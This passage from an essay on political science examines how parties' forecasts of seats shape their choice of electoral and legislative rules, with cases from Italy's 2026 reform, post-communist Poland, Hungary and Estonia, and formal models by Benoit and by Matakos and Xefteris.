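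One way to stop this cycle is to fix the order of voting. Suppose the legislators vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, each voting for the policy she prefers at every stage. If they start with *x* against *y*, then *x* wins and loses to *z*. If they start with *y* against *z*, the final result is *x*, and if they start with *x* against *z*, it is *y*. The legislators can therefore predict which policy each order leads to, so someone who wants *x* will want to start with *y* against *z*. Whichever order is in use, two of the three will prefer a different one, just as two of them always prefer a different policy.

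Riker thought this happens with institutions generally. People who keep losing under a rule come to see that the rule is part of the reason and try to replace it. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, restate the argument in terms of foresight, arguing that if people can anticipate which structures lead to which policies, their choice of structures will be as unstable as their choice of policies. In terms of the value formula, this is the case where *b* is close to zero and the forecast is close to perfect. Riker still thought institutions were worth studying. He called them "unstable constants", steady enough for political scientists to look for regularities in them.

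A legislature can make its rules harder to change than its policies. Cox and McCubbins note that the US House of Representatives can change its standing rules only by unanimous consent, by a two-thirds vote to suspend them, or after a report from the Rules Committee. But they think Riker's argument implies that such protection is weak. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so a determined majority could overrule anyone who objected that it was breaking them.

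### Why rules can outlast the decisions made under them

Riker's argument challenged the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who had argued in 1979 that committees and voting procedures explain why legislatures produce stable policies. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, distinguishes the stability of policies under a given set of rules from the stability of the rules themselves. Rules are stable as long as nobody who can change them wants to. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, illustrates the difference with children playing baseball. They have their own rule for a ball that rolls into the creek, and it holds until the child who owns the bat and ball insists on a different one and threatens to go home.

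His main reply to Riker, as Cox and McCubbins report it, is that legislators are often unsure what a new rule would produce. The same rules can support many patterns of behaviour, and nobody can predict which pattern untried rules will produce. Legislators already know how the existing rules work. If they are risk-averse, they may keep a disappointing rule because they know what to expect from it and cannot judge the alternative. They also have to build a coalition for any change, which takes time and favours.

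Costs of this kind would change Ben's threshold. Suppose he and Ann have already adopted P, and he reads the consultant's estimate before the panel meets. He can still force a return to taking turns, but doing so would cost him 1 in quarrels and lawyers' fees. Going back is then worth 4 to him rather than 5, so he will do it only if *q* is above 0.75. If it would cost him 3, he will stay with P even when he is certain to lose.

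Cox and McCubbins warn that explanations based on the cost of changing a rule can fit any outcome. If the rule survives, one can say the cost was high, and if it falls, that the cost was low. Unless someone measures the cost independently, the explanation can't be proven wrong. The cost they identify is expulsion from the party caucus. Democratic members of the House had to vote with their caucus on matters such as the choice of Speaker and committee chairs. An expelled member would lose her Democratic committee seats, her seniority on them, and probably votes at the next election. For most members, that loss would outweigh anything they could gain by siding with the other party to change the rules.

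The history of the filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote in the US Senate by prolonging debate, shows that a rule can last a long time and still depend on the majority's restraint. According to Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game*, senators proposed changes at the opening of almost every Congress from 1949. For many years these proposals failed because the existing rules required more than a simple majority to end debate on them. In 1959 the Senate added a provision that its rules carry over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules prescribe. Shepsle then imagines a majority leader who declares that each new Senate may adopt its rules afresh. The minority objects, the presiding officer puts the objection to a vote, and a simple majority rejects it and adopts the new rules, with nothing outside the Senate to stop it.

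Speaker Thomas Brackett Reed did something similar in the House in 1890. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, describe how the minority held up business by sitting in the chamber and refusing to answer to their names, so that too few members seemed to be present for a valid vote. Reed told the clerk to count them anyway. He had no authority to do so, but the majority supported him and wrote his method into the rules several weeks later.

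Muthoo and Shepsle describe a general pattern in which people design rules while they are uncertain about the circumstances in which they will use them. Each person later learns what the rules will give her in the case at hand. The members can then follow the rules, revise them by the agreed method or break them. In the shop, the consultant's estimate removes the uncertainty before the panel has decided anything, so Ben can fight the rule in time to prevent the loss. Reed's majority acted only after losing under the old rule.

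Shepsle points out that powerful people may leave a rule alone even when changing it would benefit them immediately, because they are thinking of the longer run. A majority that expects to be in the minority one day has a reason to keep minority protections. The strength of that reason depends on the majority's forecast of how soon it will lose power.

Better forecasting would therefore weaken only part of Shepsle's reply to Riker. A legislator who could predict how an untried rule would work would no longer keep the old one out of caution. She would still have to build a coalition and risk punishment from her party, and a forecast does little to help with either.

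## Parties that choose electoral systems by forecasting their seats

Legislators can predict the effects of an electoral formula more easily than those of most untried rules, because the formula converts votes into seats by arithmetic. A party with a good estimate of its votes can therefore work out how many seats each formula would give it, including formulas its country has never used.

### From votes to seats

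Suppose four parties contest a district that elects five members. Party A wins 44% of the votes, B 29%, C 16% and D 11%. Proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, and there are several formulas for doing this. The d'Hondt formula divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the five largest results win the five seats. The Sainte-Laguë formula works the same way but divides by the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on.

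| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | Votes ÷ 2 | Votes ÷ 3 | Votes ÷ 5 | Seats, d'Hondt | Seats, Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 22 | 14.67 | 8.8 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 29 | 14.5 | 9.67 | 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 5.33 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 5.5 | 3.67 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |

Under d'Hondt the five largest results are 44, 29, 22, 16 and 14.67. Three of them belong to A, so A wins three seats. Sainte-Laguë skips the division by 2, which removes A's result of 22. The five largest results are then 44, 29, 16, 14.67 and 11, and D takes the last seat. To win a second seat before a rival wins its first, a party needs twice the rival's votes under d'Hondt and three times as many under Sainte-Laguë.

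A party is seat-maximising if it supports whichever electoral system it expects to give it the most seats. If all four parties are seat-maximising and expect these votes, A wants d'Hondt, D wants Sainte-Laguë, and B and C have no preference because they get one seat either way. B and C might have a preference if they also cared that A would have a majority on its own under d'Hondt.

These preferences depend on a very precise forecast. A's third result under d'Hondt, 14.67, is only just above B's second, 14.5. If half a percentage point of the vote moves from A to B, d'Hondt gives each of them two seats, while Sainte-Laguë still gives A two and B one. B then prefers d'Hondt and A is indifferent. Across a whole country these effects partly cancel out, but a party that contests only a few districts has to account for them.

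### Benoit's model of electoral change

The political scientist Kenneth Benoit turned this reasoning into a general theory in *Models of electoral system change* (2004). In his theory, each party estimates how many seats its expected votes would win under every available system. The law changes when a group of parties that all expect to gain seats from the same alternative has enough power to pass it under the rules for changing electoral laws. Otherwise the old system stays.

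A party that is unsure how many votes it will win can average its seats under each electoral system over the possible results, weighting each result by its probability. In this model, the party values an electoral system only for the seats it expects to win under it.

In Benoit's model, a party's power to change the electoral system depends on the seats it holds now, and its interest in a change depends on the votes it expects at the next election. Suppose the five members from the example are a whole legislature that decides by majority. It will keep whichever formula it starts with. If that is Sainte-Laguë, A would gain from switching to d'Hondt, but it has only two of the five seats and no other party would gain. If it is d'Hondt, A has three seats and will block any change.

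Uncertainty can undo this stability. Suppose Sainte-Laguë is in force, and A and B think the next election is equally likely to repeat the last one or to move half a point from A to B. Under d'Hondt, A would get three seats and B one if the result repeats, and each would get two if it shifts, so A expects 2.5 seats and B expects 1.5. Under Sainte-Laguë, A gets two seats and B gets one either way. Each expects to gain half a seat from d'Hondt, and together they hold three of the five seats, so they change the law. If an exact poll had come out first, one of them would have had nothing to gain, and the change would have failed.

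Uncertainty produces an agreement here, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect, but it is between two parties at the expense of a third, D, which loses its only seat. Buchanan and Tullock asked for everyone's consent to a constitution, and D would have refused. D alone cannot block an electoral law that needs only a simple majority.

Kenneth McElwain describes two of Benoit's cases in a draft chapter of his Stanford dissertation, *Manipulating Electoral Rules*. The French Socialists could change the electoral system in 1986 because they had a parliamentary majority and did not have to bargain. In Hungary between 1994 and 1997, the larger party in the governing coalition would have gained a good deal from a system that favoured big parties, but it could not pass the change alone, and its smaller partner would have lost seats and opposed it.

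Constitutions can also raise the number of votes needed to change an electoral system. McElwain counts 663 words on electoral institutions in Norway's constitution and 26 in Japan's, which leaves the matter to parliament. A bare majority in Japan that expects to gain seats from a new system can therefore adopt it, while a Norwegian majority would have to amend the constitution.

### Learning to forecast

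To test the model, a researcher needs to know what parties expected as well as how they voted. The researcher can estimate those expectations by converting each party's standing in opinion polls into seats under each law that parliament is debating. A party's score is then the share of its deputies who voted for the law that would give it the most seats, according to the polls. With two laws to choose from, random voting would give a score of about .5. A high score is better evidence about parties than about individual deputies, because when a leadership reads the polls and tells all its deputies how to vote, one decision produces many votes that fit the model.

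Scores might rise as a democracy ages because parties learn. The political scientist Josep Colomer, in *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*, cites post-communist Poland as a clear case of leaders who learned from mistaken choices of electoral law and refined their later ones. Scores might also rise because parties that misjudge which law will help them can lose their seats and be absent from the next vote.

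Eliminating poor judges can raise the average even if no party learns anything. If a parliament has ten parties of equal size, and five score .9 and five score .3, the average is .6. If the next election removes the five poor judges, the average rises to .9. To tell elimination from learning, a researcher would have to follow the same parties from vote to vote, which is difficult when parties split, merge and disappear.

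The two explanations differ on the role of better forecasting. If parties learn, more accurate polls should make them rely more on expected seats when choosing an electoral system. If elections remove the parties that choose badly, parliaments will come to consist of parties that successfully maximise their seats, even if forecasts never improve. Colomer's account of Poland supports the learning explanation.

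### New voters and threatened parties

Carles Boix, in *Setting the rules of the game* (1999), argued from the history of the developed democracies that ruling parties choose electoral systems to maximise their own representation. They keep a system that serves them as long as the voters and their preferences stay the same, but reconsider it when the electorate changes, as it did when working-class men gained the vote.

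Boix's prediction depends on how strong the new parties are and whether one old party dominates the others. Suppose each district elects one member by plurality, so the candidate with the most votes wins. In every district, two old parties, the Conservatives and the Liberals, each get 30% of the vote, and a new Socialist party gets 40%. The Socialists win every seat. The old parties could beat them by uniting behind one candidate in each district, but because their support is equal, neither has an obvious reason to give way. Proportional representation would let them keep about 60% of the seats between them, so they have good reason to adopt it.

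Boix found that old parties moved from plurality or majority voting to proportional representation when new parties were strong and no old party was dominant, and kept the old system otherwise. For example, if the Conservatives have 50% of the vote and the Liberals 10%, the Conservatives already beat the Socialists under plurality, and opponents of socialism know whom to support. The Conservatives therefore keep the old system. The old parties also keep it if the Socialists have only 15%, because no old party is in danger.

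Sweden fits this account. Colomer reports that a Conservative government introduced universal suffrage and proportional representation together in 1907, while the Socialists were gaining ground. The government gave the vote to people likely to oppose it, but proportional representation limited how many seats it could lose to them.

Boix infers parties' calculations from the circumstances in which they acted. Parties in the early twentieth century had no monthly polls. According to McElwain, Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman (2004) reanalyzed Boix's data and found that uncertainty severely limited these parties' ability to manipulate electoral systems to their advantage.

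The French political scientist Maurice Duverger held that plurality voting tends to produce two large parties and proportional representation tends to produce several. Colomer thought the number of parties also influenced the choice of electoral system. In *It's parties that choose electoral systems (or Duverger's Law upside down)* (2005), he tested this on 219 elections in 87 countries since the nineteenth century. He found that where a few parties dominated, they tended to establish majority rule, and that countries adopting proportional representation already had many parties.

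To compare party systems, researchers count the "effective number" of parties, which gives large parties more weight than small ones. The usual method squares each party's share of the vote, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. The four parties with 44, 29, 16 and 11% of the votes give an effective number of about 3.2 rather than 4. Colomer expects pressure for proportional representation to grow as this number rises, since more parties then stand to gain from it.

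He also describes a "micro-mega rule". Large parties prefer small assemblies and districts with few seats, while small parties prefer the opposite. The four-party example shows why. If the district had one seat, A would win it with 44% of the votes. With five seats, d'Hondt gives A three, or 60%. With twenty, A gets nine, or 45%, and D gets two, up from none. A party can therefore change the result without changing the formula, by changing the number of seats in each district.

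The order of events supports Colomer's claim that parties shape electoral systems, because proportional representation cannot have created parties that existed before it. But that order doesn't explain why the parties wanted proportional representation. A country with deep religious or regional divisions might have many parties and also a widespread belief that each group deserves its share of seats. Comparing how each party voted on the electoral system with its prospects in the polls would give better evidence of its motive.

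Colomer's account also makes it hard to use the adoption of proportional representation as evidence of how well parties could forecast. He expects parties to choose inclusive systems, which give seats to many parties, both when they can't tell how much support they have and when they expect to lose ground. In the first case, being risk-averse, they protect themselves against losing everything. In the second, they can see that new rivals are about to overtake them, and they protect the seats they can still save.

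A constitutional assembly that adopts proportional representation may seem to be choosing behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty when the old ruling party has seen the seat forecasts and is limiting its losses. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the new law alone and has to establish what each party knew when it voted.

### Members who forecast their own seats

McElwain points out a further weakness in explanations that treat a party as a single decision-maker. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed alone for almost four decades under a system in which each voter chose one candidate in a district with several seats. Its leaders proposed single-member districts in 1956, and a mixture of single-member districts and proportional representation in 1973 and 1991. Newspaper simulations showed large gains for the party. One from 1973 projected that its share of lower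 house seats would rise from 55.2% to 78.9%, and one from 1991 projected a rise to as much as 75%. Parliament passed none of these proposals, and the leaders withdrew some before a full vote.

The opposition parties did not have the votes to block the change. McElwain attributes its failure to the party's own younger members, who had won their seats through personal support in their districts and might have lost them if the boundaries moved. The change would probably have helped the party overall but hurt many of the members who had to vote for it. These members could credibly refuse because they could win without the party's endorsement. McElwain expects members to accept more risk where the leadership controls who can stand.

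A projection of a party's total seats therefore does not determine what its members want. A forecast of each member's result might even make a change harder to pass. Backbenchers who knew only that the party would gain might hope to share in the gain, but if they knew which of them would lose, the losers would have the same reason to object as Ben has when the consultant names Ann.

McElwain tested the wider argument on electoral changes in about twenty advanced democracies after the Second World War. The chance of a change depended on agreement within parties, how parliamentary seats were divided between parties, and whether the constitution fixed the electoral system.

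### Italy's majority bonus

Italy's parliament changed its electoral law in October 2026, and the polling company YouTrend published seat projections throughout the dispute. Under the old law, known as the Rosatellum, about a third of members were elected in single-member constituencies and the rest by proportional representation. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition of her Brothers of Italy party, Forza Italia and the League proposed to abolish the constituencies and give the winning side bonus seats.

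According to Teleborsa's *Mattarella promulga la Legge elettorale* (2026), Italy's new electoral law will give 70 extra deputies and 35 extra senators, up to a cap, to an alliance or party that wins at least 42% of the votes in both houses. Every alliance must name its candidate for prime minister before the election. *Italy's lower house advances electoral reform to Senate* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the seats will be shared proportionally, without a bonus, if nobody reaches 42% or if different alliances win the two houses.

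The coalition defended the bonus as a way to produce stable governments. In the bill's explanatory report, published by the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house, its sponsors describe the bonus as a limited correction that applies only under conditions fixed in advance. KSAT's *Italy's parliament gives final approval to Meloni's electoral reform* (2026) reports that they also wanted to reduce the post-election bargaining that has often led to fragile governments. The centre-left opposition called it a "scam law". The Straits Times' *Italian Senate clears Meloni's electoral reform amid opposition resistance* reports that former prime minister Matteo Renzi told the government it wanted the law because it feared defeat.

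When the coalition filed the bill in February, the projections supported Renzi's suspicion. Virgilio's *Nuova legge elettorale "Stabilicum" voluta da Meloni* describes a YouTrend estimate in which the old law would give neither side a clear majority, while the new one would give Meloni's centre-right 228 of the 400 seats in the lower house. Benoit's model predicts that, given such projections, a seat-maximising coalition with the votes to change the law would do so.

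L'Indipendente's *La priorità legislativa del governo è diventata la nuova legge elettorale* (2026) reports that a new draft of the bill in May dropped a proposed run-off and lowered the cap on the winner's seats. The threshold for the bonus rose from 40% to 42%. Picariello's *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale. Ora tocca alla Consulta* (2026) attributes the smaller bonus and higher threshold partly to pressure from Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, so the coalition did not make all these changes for its own benefit.

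The projections had also changed by then. Corriere della Calabria's *Effetto Stabilicum, come cambierebbero gli equilibri in Parlamento* (2026) gives YouTrend's May figures, and L'Identità's *Stabilicum o la catena, sovranità popolare o cooptazione europeista* adds the vote shares behind them and the losing side's seats. Libero Quotidiano's *Youtrend, chi vince con la nuova legge elettorali* gives later projections for two scenarios, in which National Future, the nationalist party of the former general Roberto Vannacci, either joins the centre-right or runs alone. A majority in the lower house needs 201 seats.

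| Projected votes | Centre-right seats, old law | Centre-right seats, new law | Centre-left seats, old law | Centre-left seats, new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: centre-left ahead, 45.1% to 45% | 179 | 146 | 200 | 216 |
| Later: centre-right ahead with Vannacci, 48.5% to 44.7% | 204 | 222 | 182 | 160 |
| Later: centre-left ahead, 44.7% to 42.3%, Vannacci alone | 169 | 141 | 201 | 222 |

In every row the new law helps whoever is ahead and hurts the other side. In the May row, Meloni's side loses 33 seats through its own bill, yet the coalition continued with it. That row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that the coalition was trying to maximise its seats.

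The lead in that row was a tenth of a percentage point. In an opinion article, L'Identità noted that polls have a margin of error of about two points and that one might as well toss a coin. Suppose each side had an even chance of finishing just ahead, and the new law would treat both sides alike. The centre-right would get either 216 seats or 146, an average of 181, compared with 179 under the old law. The centre-left would also average 181, compared with 200 under the old law. A tenth of a point would hardly change the result under the old law, so these are fair estimates of what each side could expect.

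On this estimate, the centre-left had a clear reason to oppose the law even when the projection showed it winning, because the law removed the advantage it had from the old constituencies. Analysts cited by The Straits Times suggested that those constituencies might favour it. The centre-right stood to gain almost no expected seats, but the law gave it about an even chance of a majority, which it had little hope of winning under the old system. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il centrodestra all'opera per cambiare la legge elettorale* reported early in the year that the centre-right coalition thought a draw worse than the risk that reform might backfire.

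A party that wants to govern doesn't value every seat equally. The seat that completes a majority may be worth more than the fifty before it, so a gamble between 216 and 146 seats can be more attractive than a safe 179. The coalition still chose a procedure by its forecast outcome, but the outcome it cared about was control of the government. Under Benoit's model, which counts only expected seats, it would have had little reason to act.

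The other two rows of the table show that, under either law, the centre-right wins if Vannacci's party is in its alliance and the centre-left wins if it is not. The Straits Times reported in September that Meloni had rejected suggestions of a pact with him. According to KSAT, some members of her coalition feared that his party would take enough votes to keep the coalition below 42%. On 9 October, the day after the final vote, Briotti (2026) published a new projection in *Youtrend* that gave the centre-right 223 seats with Vannacci, and the centre-left 221 if he ran alone.

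Ben could not influence the panel, but Meloni's alliance can affect which projection comes true by deciding whether to include Vannacci. She can therefore use the forecasts to choose an electoral rule and an alliance together, and they may change her choice of both. The law's effect on her opponents also depends on what she decides, so they have to guess her decision before they know whether the law will help them.

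The rule about naming a candidate for prime minister calls for a different kind of forecast, because it might change how people vote by provoking a quarrel within the opposition, without changing how votes become seats. LaC News24's *Legge elettorale, la riforma può diventare un boomerang per Meloni* explains that the centre-right already has an obvious leader, whereas the rule would force the two largest opposition parties to choose early between Elly Schlein of the Democratic Party and Giuseppe Conte of the Five Star Movement.

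The Constitutional Court may strike the rule out. Ignazio La Russa, the president of the Senate and a member of the governing camp, said that striking it out would give the left undue help, according to Notizie.it's *La Russa, Consulta e legge elettorale*. He also defended the rule on its merits, saying that it obliges parties to propose the person they had promised to support. Francesco Boccia, who leads the Democratic Party's senators, replied that La Russa should not judge the court by what suited the majority at elections. An inherited preference for the rule would reverse if the two sides changed places, but nobody can observe what La Russa would say if the right were the side without a leader.

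Individual members had forecasts of their own, as in Japan. In July the coalition lost a secret ballot on letting voters choose between candidates on a party's list, because some of its own deputies voted against the proposal. Meloni brought it back in the Senate, which passed it. KSAT notes complaints that such provisions would make campaigning more expensive for individual candidates. Before the final vote in the lower house, Meloni warned members of all three governing parties that the government might face a crisis if they defeated the reform. They passed it by 227 votes to 164 in another secret ballot. Her warning makes the vote hard to interpret as evidence of how members expected the reform to affect their seats, since deputies who expected the new law to hurt them might have feared an early election more.

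Avvenire's *Udienze e ricorsi, procede su un doppio binario la "caccia" allo "Stabilicum"* (2026) reported on 9 November, after the vote, that a civic network had filed challenges in 26 courts, but that no opposition member of parliament had yet asked the Constitutional Court to suspend the law, although they could do so directly. They may have delayed because the law, which they had called a scam, is forecast to give them a majority if Vannacci runs alone. Avvenire does not explain the delay, and the members may simply have been preparing their case.

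## When forecasts of seats do not explain the choice

Italian parties in 2026 could read a new seat projection every few weeks. Many parties that have chosen electoral systems knew far less about their prospects, and some backed a system that ruined them. Others kept the old system even though they were projected to win more seats under a new one. Voters and citizens' assemblies have also helped choose electoral systems, although they had no seats to win.

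### Parties that misjudged their support

At the Round Table talks in early 1989, Poland's ruling communists and the opposition movement Solidarity negotiated the first partly free election in the Soviet bloc. They reserved 65% of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for the communists and their allies. Candidates would compete for the other 35% and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. Most provinces would elect two senators, and a candidate needed more than half the votes to win in the first round.

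The communists did not expect to lose power. Stanisław Ciosek, one of their negotiators, later recalled that they had thought the two sides had roughly equal chances in an election, which would have given them about half of the Senate. Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and all 161 of the Sejm seats open to it. An independent won the other Senate seat. Two small parties that had been loyal to the communists then changed sides, and by September Solidarity led the government.

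In *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, Kaminski (1999) argues that the communists agreed to the election because they overestimated their popular support. He also finds that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote instead, and that the communists would have done far better under it.

Under the single transferable vote, voters in a district with several seats rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. Votes she doesn't need and votes for eliminated candidates pass to those voters' next choices. In a four-seat district the quota is just over a fifth of the votes, so a party with 30% can expect one of the four seats, while under majority voting it would probably win none.

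A party that expects half the votes sees little difference between the two systems. Under the transferable vote it expects two of the four seats, and under majority voting it has about an even chance of winning all four or none, which also averages two. The transferable vote protects a party whose forecast is too optimistic, but the communists did not know how much they needed that protection. Taagepera and Kaminski (2025), in *The Tailor of Marrakech*, add that nobody at the Round Table had expert advice on electoral systems, and that this ignorance helped Solidarity to win.

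Hungary's communists made a similar mistake in the same year. Kenneth Benoit and John Schiemann studied how the government and opposition bargained over the 1989 electoral law. The ruling party wanted mostly single-member districts, where it hoped its well-known local figures would win, while much of the opposition wanted party lists. The two sides compromised on 176 district seats and 210 list seats. At the 1990 election the communists' successor, the Socialist Party, won about 11% of the list vote and 33 seats, 32 of them from the lists its predecessor had been reluctant to accept.

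In the title of a 2005 article, Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman called parties that choose electoral rules under extreme uncertainty "strategic fools." Like Benoit's parties, these want seats, but they cannot tell which system would provide them. A party facing a country's first free election may not know which other parties will run, what voters want, or how an unfamiliar formula will work, so it can follow Benoit's reasoning exactly and still choose badly.

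In *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), Kaminski concludes that Polish parties tried to maximise their seats between 1989 and 1993. Yet they supported the law that would in fact have given them the most seats only about as often as they supported its closest competitor. He attributes these mistakes to a lack of technical skill, biased polls, unexpected shifts in opinion, and parties and alliances that formed after parliament passed the law. He found no significant difference between types of party.

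This result is consistent with a party that always follows its forecast. Suppose a party would gain from law X if it won more than 20% of the votes, and from law Y otherwise. Its polls put it at 22%, but they are typically wrong by about five points in either direction. The party should back X, but about one time in three Y will turn out to have been better. If the polls also overstate its support by two points on average, it will back the wrong law half the time. An observer who compared its choices with the polls would conclude that it always tried to maximise its seats, while one who compared them with the election results would think it chose at random.

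Kaminski also found that Polish parties became much more effective at manipulating electoral law over those four years. Estonia's politicians became bolder before they became more accurate, according to Rein Taagepera, an Estonian-born specialist in electoral systems who advised them during the late 1980s. For the 1990 election, Estonia's communists opposed any party-list system because the party's name would have made even its popular candidates lose. They proposed giving each voter one vote for one person, which suited well-known local officials. The opposition wanted lists, and the two sides settled on the single transferable vote.

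Two years later Estonia's politicians knew about many more electoral systems but had little sense of how they worked. After long bargaining they combined Finnish, Israeli and German features in a law that Taagepera calls "a fruit salad". It made voters choose individual candidates but filled most seats from closed party lists. The former communist managers, who expected to lose, had enough votes to block any decision and wanted to delay the election as long as possible. They had no use for an accurate forecast of each system's effects because they preferred no decision to any of the systems.

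### Large parties that turned down extra seats

For decades the Flemish Christian Democrats were the largest party in Belgium and were almost always in government. Belgium elects its parliament by proportional representation, and most simulations showed that the party would win more seats under a majority system, but it opposed the change. The Dutch Christian Democrats were in the same position and made the same choice. In their working paper *Strategic motivations in electoral reforms*, Pilet and Bol cite both parties as evidence that a party may be satisfied with the power it already has. Pilet had studied the Belgian case on its own in 2008.

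In a country where coalitions govern, a party can win more seats on average under one electoral system but govern less often. Suppose a party wins 60 of 200 seats at every election under proportional representation and joins the government after nine elections in ten. Under a majority system it would win either 120 seats or 40, with equal chances. Its average would rise by a third, to 80 seats, but it would govern only half the time. If governing alone for a term is worth 1 to the party and sharing power is worth 0.6, proportional representation gives it 0.54 per election and the majority system 0.5. The party can therefore reject the system that would give it more seats and still be choosing based on outcomes, because it expects to gain more from governing under proportional representation.

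Pilet and Bol tested whether parties generally behave like this. They scored 103 parties from 14 debates about electoral reform on a four-step scale, from fully against the reform to fully in favour, and asked specialists on those debates to check the scores. The reform failed in ten of the debates. For 59 of the parties, they could also use a published simulation that recalculated the seats from an earlier election as if the proposed system had been in place.

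The simulated gain or loss had almost no relation to a party's position (*p* = 0.65). A statistical model that used only this figure placed 39% of the parties on the correct step of the scale. The share of the previous 25 years that a party had spent in government predicted its position much better. The equation, fitted to 101 parties, implies that a party that had never governed had about a 60% chance of being fully in favour of reform, compared with about 14% for a party that had always governed. Parties that had received fewer seats than their vote share warranted also tended to favour reform more, but this relation was weaker (*p* = 0.065).

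The evidence against seat forecasts is less decisive than it looks. Parties usually keep their own simulations secret, so the published ones may differ from what the parties expected. Parties in the same debate are also not independent observations, since one party's extra seats come from the others. Pilet and Bol combined all three measures in one model, which classified 58% of the parties correctly. But the draft prints the same three constants for this model as for one of the simpler models, which looks like a copying error, so its figures need checking.

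Pilet and Bol suggest three reasons why parties might disregard a simulation. Politicians may rely on rules of thumb, such as the idea that big parties do best under majority rule. They may have to announce a position before anyone has done the calculation, and then find it awkward to change it. Or they may distrust the calculation because a new system will change how people vote. A simulation based on old votes might show a party with 30% of the vote winning most single-member districts against rivals with 25% and 20%. If those rivals unite behind one candidate in each district, the largest party could lose nearly everywhere.

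A better forecast would weaken all three reasons, though not equally. With a quick and trusted projection, parties would no longer rely on rules of thumb, and they would see the results before committing themselves. But predicting how voters and rival parties will react is much harder than recalculating old votes, and a party that distrusts such predictions has good reason to stay cautious.

Pilet and Bol conclude that parties look both back and ahead. They borrow a distinction between "peasants", who judge by their present experience, and "bankers", who use the past only to predict the future. A peasant in the Flemish Christian Democrats would be content with the party's years in office, and a banker would take those years as the best available evidence that it would stay in office. Time in government is itself an outcome, so its strong effect in the data is evidence against Benoit's measure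 of what parties want, but it does not show that they put principle first.

### Agreeing to a gamble

Uncertainty led the Flemish Christian Democrats to keep the old system, but it can also lead rivals to adopt a new one. In *An Economic Model of Strategic Electoral Rule Choice Under Uncertainty*, Matakos and Xefteris (2011) consider two large parties, either of which might come first, and a small party that never will. The country starts with proportional representation. The largest party in parliament can propose giving a share *l* of all the seats to the winner as a bonus and dividing the rest in proportion to votes.

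A party with half the seats or fewer values each seat, because seats help it bargain over ministries and committee posts. A party with a majority can govern alone, which is worth 1 to it, and gains nothing from further seats. The small party always opposes the bonus, because it would lose seats under the bonus and could never win it.

If everyone knows which of the two large parties will win and the law requires the consent of both, they keep proportional representation, because the certain loser would give up seats to the bonus and never receive it. Matakos and Xefteris show that if either party might win, the proposer will choose no bonus or the smallest one that guarantees a majority to whichever party comes first.

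If the small party has a share *v* of the votes, the two large parties share 1 − *v*, so the winner has at least (1 − *v*)/2. If the bonus is a share *l* of the seats, the winner gets at least (1 − *l*)(1 − *v*)/2 + *l* of them. Setting this equal to one half gives the smallest bonus that guarantees the winner half the seats, *l* = *v*/(1 + *v*). If the small party has 20% of the votes, this bonus is a sixth of the seats.

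Suppose each large party expects between 30% and 50% of the votes, with every figure in that range equally likely. Under proportional representation, each expects 40% of the seats, which it values at 0.4. With a bonus of one sixth of the seats, the winner governs alone, which it values at 1. The loser has 35% of the votes on average and gets about 29% of the seats. Each large party has an even chance of winning, so its expected value under the bonus is about 0.65, and both agree to it. The small party's share of the seats falls from 20% to under 17%.

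The two parties don't have to be evenly matched. A party that expects between 22% and 42% of the votes has only a one in ten chance of reaching the 40% it needs to come first. It would still accept the bonus, because governing alone is valuable enough to raise the party's expected payoff from 0.32 to about 0.33. The model therefore predicts that such an agreement would survive a strong forecast and collapse shortly before the forecast became certain.

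Ann and Ben's agreement over the shop collapsed much earlier, when Ben's chance of winning fell below 37.5%, because he had more to lose by agreeing. Without an agreement they would take turns, which was worth 5 to Ben, while losing was worth only 2. The weaker party here loses only a few percentage points of its seats. A party used to sharing power after most elections, as the Flemish Christian Democrats were, would have much more to lose. A party that valued proportional representation at 0.7 would refuse the bonus even in an evenly matched contest.

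Matakos and Xefteris extend the model to parties that also care about policy. When the two large parties are far apart on policy, each fears a government run entirely by the other, and they may keep proportional representation as insurance. The researchers suggest that such polarisation long prevented Greece and Italy from moving to more majoritarian systems.

They also compare the model with Greek law. In 2008 Greece's parliament adopted a bonus of 50 seats, exactly a sixth of its 300. The two largest parties had together won about 80% of the votes in the previous year's election, and the model recommends a bonus of that size for such a result. The match is striking, but it is weak evidence because a few laws from one country could fit several theories. British elections have usually given the winning party a larger advantage than the model requires.

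### Choosers with other motives

Politicians also have beliefs about what makes an election fair. In *Why Politicians Like Electoral Institutions* (2006), Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp examined surveys of legislators and parliamentary candidates in several democracies. They found that self-interest influenced these politicians' opinions on changing the rules, but so did their ideology and their views about democracy.

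Belief and interest are hard to separate in such answers. Someone who believes that every group deserves its share of seats may join a small party for that reason, and someone who joins a small party for other reasons may come to find proportionality attractive. Both would give the same answer. They also risk nothing by giving it, whereas they might lose their seats over a vote in parliament. The British Labour Party officially favoured a more proportional system before it won the 1997 election, although its members disagreed about it. Pilet and Bol note that the party's line changed once it was in power.

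People who will never sit in parliament can also judge a procedure by whether they expect to win. In *If I'll win it, I want it* (2020), the political scientist Hannah Werner found that people are more likely to support a referendum on a policy if they want the policy and believe that most others do too. Because the majority wins a referendum, a belief about what most people want is also a forecast of the result.

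Some people support referendums on all kinds of questions, including those they expect to lose, so not every supporter is an opportunist. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so those who want a policy often expect it to win. This makes it hard to tell from a survey whether they favour a vote because they want the policy or because they think it will win. Researchers could separate the two by showing randomly chosen respondents an accurate poll in which their side is in the minority.

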